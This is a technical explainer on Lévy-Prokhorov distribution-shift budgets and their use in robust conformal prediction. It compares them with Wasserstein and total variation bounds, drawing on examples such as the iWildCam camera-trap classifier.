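Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a budget with two limits. Every input may move by up to ε, and then a fraction ρ of them may go anywhere. For a given ε, the distance between two distributions is

LP_ε(P, Q) = minimum over couplings of the probability that d(x, y) > ε

and the budget allows every Q for which this is at most ρ. With ε = 0 the budget is a total variation ball, and with ρ = 0 it is a W-infinity ball. Harel and Mannor had proposed the same distance in 2012, under the name "perturbed variation".

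Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the two steps describe the ball exactly. For any Q in the ball, the coupling that achieves the minimum moves at most a fraction ρ of the inputs by more than ε. Making only the moves of ε or less gives an intermediate distribution within W-infinity distance ε of P. The remaining moves affect at most a fraction ρ of the inputs, so the intermediate distribution is within total variation distance ρ of Q.

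Conversely, suppose a W-infinity step of at most ε is followed by a total variation step of at most ρ. An input can end up more than ε from where it started only if the second step changed it, and that step changes at most a fraction ρ of inputs.

The worst-case failure rate is

P(D ≤ ε) + ρ, capped at 1

This bound comes from the fuller version of Strassen's theorem. The adversary can reach it by moving every input within ε of the failure set into that set, then replacing a fraction ρ of the others with failing inputs.

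To see what the second limit adds, suppose every input in the normal example rises by 0.1 and the largest 1% rise by another 5. The actual failure rate is then 1%. Each budget below is just large enough to include the shift.

| Budget | Fitted size | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| W-infinity | 5.1 | 64% |
| W1 | 0.15 | 5.5% |
| Total variation | 0.048 | 4.8% |
| W2 | 0.52 | 3.9% |
| Lévy-Prokhorov | ε = 0.1, ρ = 1% | 1.0% |

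A single radius has to cover both parts of the shift, so the adversary can use all of it on whichever kind of move causes the most failures. Setting a separate limit for each part prevents this.

The disadvantage is that the worst-case failure rate never falls below ρ, however far away the failure set is, whereas under W1 and W2 a wider safety margin lowers the rate. A one-in-a-million guarantee would need evidence that fewer than one input in a million will change by more than ε.

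### Prediction sets for a classifier

Aolaritei and colleagues apply this budget to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of just one. The set is meant to contain the right label for, say, 90% of images. Each label's score is minus the natural logarithm of the classifier's probability for it, so unlikely labels have high scores. The method uses a calibration sample of images with known labels to find the threshold that 90% of the right labels' scores don't exceed, with a small correction for the sample size. The set for a new image contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

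Here a failure is an image whose right label is missing from the set. The problem is then as simple as the parcel example, since the input is a single number, the right label's score, and the distance to failure is the gap between that score and the threshold.

If the scores shift within a Lévy-Prokhorov budget, the method can keep its 90% guarantee by choosing the threshold for 90% + ρ coverage and then adding ε to it. For ρ = 2% and ε = 1, it takes the threshold that covers 92% of the calibration scores and adds 1. Adding 1 means a label needs 1/e, or about 37%, of the probability it would otherwise need. If ρ is 10% or more, no finite threshold is enough, because the adversary can give a tenth of the images arbitrarily high scores.

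A budget for images carries over to scores if the score changes by at most k per unit of distance between images. The limit ε then becomes kε, while ρ stays the same.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a lower figure. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves a version that holds for the particular sample used, with a chosen confidence 1 − β. This version raises the percentage by a further √(ln(1/β)/(2K)), where K is the number of calibration images. For the 8,154 photographs in the known-site test set and 95% confidence, the increase is 1.4 percentage points. The proof treats the images as independent, but camera traps take photographs in bursts, so the increase should be larger in practice. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two adjustments for safe planning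 in changing surroundings.

### What the experiments used for ε and ρ

In two experiments, Aolaritei and colleagues created the shift themselves, using ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel value and gave a fraction p of the images a wrong label. The three settings paired u = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with p = 1%, 2.5% and 5%, respectively. They set ρ = p and ε = 2u, and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the right label.

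Over 30 random splits of the data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below 90% as the noise and the share of wrong labels grew. The Lévy-Prokhorov version kept its coverage in every setting. Another robust method, based on the chi-squared divergence, also kept its coverage, but only after the researchers tuned its radius separately for each setting. The two robust methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

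The way the shift was made determines ρ but not ε. In theory, ε should be ku, where k is the fastest rate at which the score can change. Estimates of k gave a very loose bound, so 2 was used in its place because it proved sufficient. Random noise usually changes a score much less than the most damaging change of the same size would, so ε = 2u may be far too small for an attacker with the same limit u.

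iWildCam had no known u or p. The researchers calibrated on the known sites, tested on the new ones, and tried combinations of ε from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 2%. Ordinary conformal prediction, with both limits at zero, missed the 90% target. Raising either limit helped, and a larger ε made up for a smaller ρ. The combinations that just reached 90% gave sets of about 7 labels out of 182.

This shows that a small budget would have been enough, but an ecologist couldn't have chosen it in advance, because finding the right combinations required labelled photographs from the new sites. Aolaritei and colleagues leave the estimation of ε and ρ to future work.

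A ρ of 2% was enough, even though 39% of one camera's photographs would need new labels within about a month, because the iWildCam budget applies to scores. If deer replace wild pigs and the classifier recognizes both equally well, the species mix changes but the scores hardly do. Such a budget applies to only one classifier, so a retrained classifier needs a new one.

### From an average move to two limits

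An analyst who already has a W1 or W2 radius can convert it into ε and ρ. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds t with probability at most its average divided by t. Under the best coupling for W_p, the average of d^p is at most δ^p, so for every ε

fraction of inputs that move further than ε ≤ (δ/ε)^p

Every distribution in the W_p ball is therefore also in the Lévy-Prokhorov ball with ρ = (δ/ε)^p, which gives

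failure rate ≤ P(D ≤ ε) + (δ/ε)^p

The analyst can choose the ε that makes this smallest. In the normal example with a W2 radius of 0.1, the choices work out as follows:

| ε | P(D ≤ ε) | (δ/ε)² | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.00% | 1.01% |
| 1.7 | 0.11% | 0.35% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 3.98% | 0.11% | 4.09% |

The best bound, 0.46%, is close to the exact worst case of 0.33%. For W1 with the same radius, the best ε is about 2.3, and the bound is 5.1%, compared with an exact worst case of 3.9%.

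The best bound is never more than twice the exact rate. If ε equals the reach, r*, the first term is P(D ≤ r*), which is the exact rate. The second term is the average of (D/r*)^p over all inputs, counting those beyond the reach as zero. Since D/r* is at most 1 for inputs within the reach, the second term is no larger than the first.

The two limits, ε and ρ, should stay separate. The classical Lévy-Prokhorov metric uses one number, τ, for both, and Liu and colleagues show that τ is at most δ^(p/(p+1)). For a W2 radius of 0.1, this bound is 0.215, and using it for both ε and ρ gives a failure rate of 21.5% instead of 0.46%. The value of τ also depends on the unit of distance, because τ limits both a distance and a probability.

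The conversion doesn't work in reverse unless the distance between inputs is limited. Liu and colleagues show that replacing a fraction ρ of the inputs gives a W_p distance of at most M·ρ^(1/p), where M is the largest possible distance between two inputs. For colour photographs, M is 1 when d is the largest change in any one colour value. If we ignore labels, replacing 1% of the photographs then needs a W1 radius of at most 0.01, but may need a W2 radius as high as 0.1. That is about 25/255, three times the limit in the standard attack.

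### Measuring the drift

Suppose one photograph in 10,000 becomes an outlier at a distance of 50 from its original, and nothing else changes. The W-infinity distance is 50, W2 is 0.5 and W1 is 0.005. A sample of 1,000 photographs has a 90% chance of containing no such outlier, and all three estimates would then be zero, which is an error of only 0.005 for W1 but 50 for W-infinity. No finite sample can put an upper limit on W-infinity without an assumption about the largest possible move.

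A team can use a sample to bound the fraction of large moves. It can mount an old and a new camera side by side and take 1,000 independent pairs of photographs. If no pair differs by more than ε, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs do. Pairing the photographs is one possible coupling, so 0.3% is also an upper limit for ρ, with the same confidence.

The old and new photographs usually show different moments, so they don't come in pairs. In that case, Harel and Mannor's method links each photograph in one sample to every photograph in the other that lies within ε of it, then finds the largest set of one-to-one matches among these links. The share of photographs left unmatched is the estimate of ρ.

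The estimate approaches the true value as the sample size grows, but the sample size needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Harel and Mannor prove this for inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the true ρ is zero, but in 26 dimensions with ε = 0.5 the estimate exceeds 50% with at least 99% probability for every sample size from 37 to about 22,000. Two random points on such a sphere are usually about 1.4 apart, so most points have no partner within 0.5.

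W1 and W2 estimates fail on the same samples. Both true distances are zero, but if every pairing moves more than half the points by over 0.5, the average move exceeds 0.25 and the root-mean-square move exceeds 0.35. These distances may be no easier to estimate for real photographs, since Liu and colleagues cite estimates that CIFAR-10 photographs vary in about 26 independent ways and ImageNet photographs in 26 to 43.

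Repeating the measurement doesn't expose the error. Harel and Mannor show that estimates from different samples agree closely in any dimension, so they can all be wrong by about the same amount.

Scores avoid this problem because they have only one dimension. But computing the score of the right label requires knowing that label, and an ecologist who has labelled photographs from the new site can count the classifier's failures there directly. A budget is more useful if it is fitted to earlier camera moves and applied to the next one. Even then, there may be too few photographs for a precise estimate, since the median iWildCam camera has 194. A share of about 10% estimated from 194 independent photographs has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the biggest ρ that Aolaritei and colleagues tried.

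### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A Wasserstein radius gives the size of the moves but doesn't fix whether different photographs move together. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, study how much this matters to someone who estimates an average from n measurements. They compare three kinds of shift, each with a W2 radius of ε:

- A constant shift adds the same amount to every measurement.
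- An independent shift changes each measurement by a common rule that ignores the other measurements.
- A joint shift can use the whole sample to decide how to change each measurement.

If each measurement has standard deviation σ, the worst-case mean squared error is ε² + σ²/n for a constant shift and (ε + σ/√n)² for a joint shift. For an independent shift it is ε² + σ²/(n − 1), unless ε is very small. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the errors are:

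| Change to the measurements | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Random noise with mean zero | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| Worst constant shift | 0.0200 | 0.0101 |
| Worst independent shift | 0.0201 | 0.0101 |
| Worst joint shift | 0.0400 | 0.0121 |

Random noise of the same size averages out as the sample grows, but a shift that all the measurements share does not. For example, taking more photographs with an ageing sensor won't correct its bias. The worst joint shift increases the error further by moving the sample average in whichever direction it is already off, and choosing that direction requires knowing the true average.

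Chao and Dobriban prove that the ordinary sample average is the best possible estimate under all three shifts, at any radius. Under a total variation budget, a few extreme outliers can make that average very inaccurate, and estimators like the median do better. Chao and Dobriban use hospital scans as an example of when a Wasserstein budget fits, since each hospital's imaging technique slightly alters all of its images. *WILDS* likewise reports that differences in staining are probably the main variation between hospitals in its tissue images.

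### Does drift look for the worst case?

Every bound that assumes a shift aimed at a classifier's weak points may overstate the failure rate, because weather and animals don't target those points. Natural causes are unlikely to produce Chao and Dobriban's worst joint shift, for example. Similarly, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* that when an image generator's data drift within a W2 ball, some shift in the ball forces an error proportional to the square of the radius on any method. The actual drift may be a different shift.

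Preparing for the worst case can also make a classifier worse. *WILDS* tested group distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the camera with the highest loss. The resulting classifier had a macro F1 score of 23.9 on the new sites, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. This gives reason for caution about worst-case training, but it is weak evidence against Wasserstein budgets, because the adversary in the group method can only give more weight to known cameras and can't create new backgrounds.

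The usual reply is that nobody knows what the next shift will be. Jeon and colleagues found that even a camera's own earlier photographs are a poor guide to later ones. On 20 cameras, classifiers updated with all earlier photographs from the site averaged 82.2% accuracy on the next interval, compared with 90.4% for classifiers trained on photographs from every interval. They attribute the gap mainly to the shift between intervals. Their simple rules for predicting whether an update would help did about as well as guessing.

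Drift can also be as harmful as the worst case, even though no one intends it. When every input in the normal example rose by 0.1, the failure rate matched the W-infinity bound because all the inputs moved towards failure. A sensor that darkens could have the same effect on a classifier that struggles with dark photographs. The W1 and W2 bounds are harder to defend as forecasts of drift, because drift would reach them only if it moved the inputs closest to failure and no others.

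If the next site resembles earlier ones, an ecologist may not need a worst-case budget. If she measures the failure rate at 48 sites chosen at random from a region and then picks a 49th in the same way, the chance that the new site is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 49, about 2%, whatever form the shift takes. *WILDS* assigned its cameras to the training and test sets at random, so this reasoning applies to the benchmark, but not to a survey that moves to another continent. There, the ecologist has to assume a limit on the shift because data from the earlier sites can't establish one.
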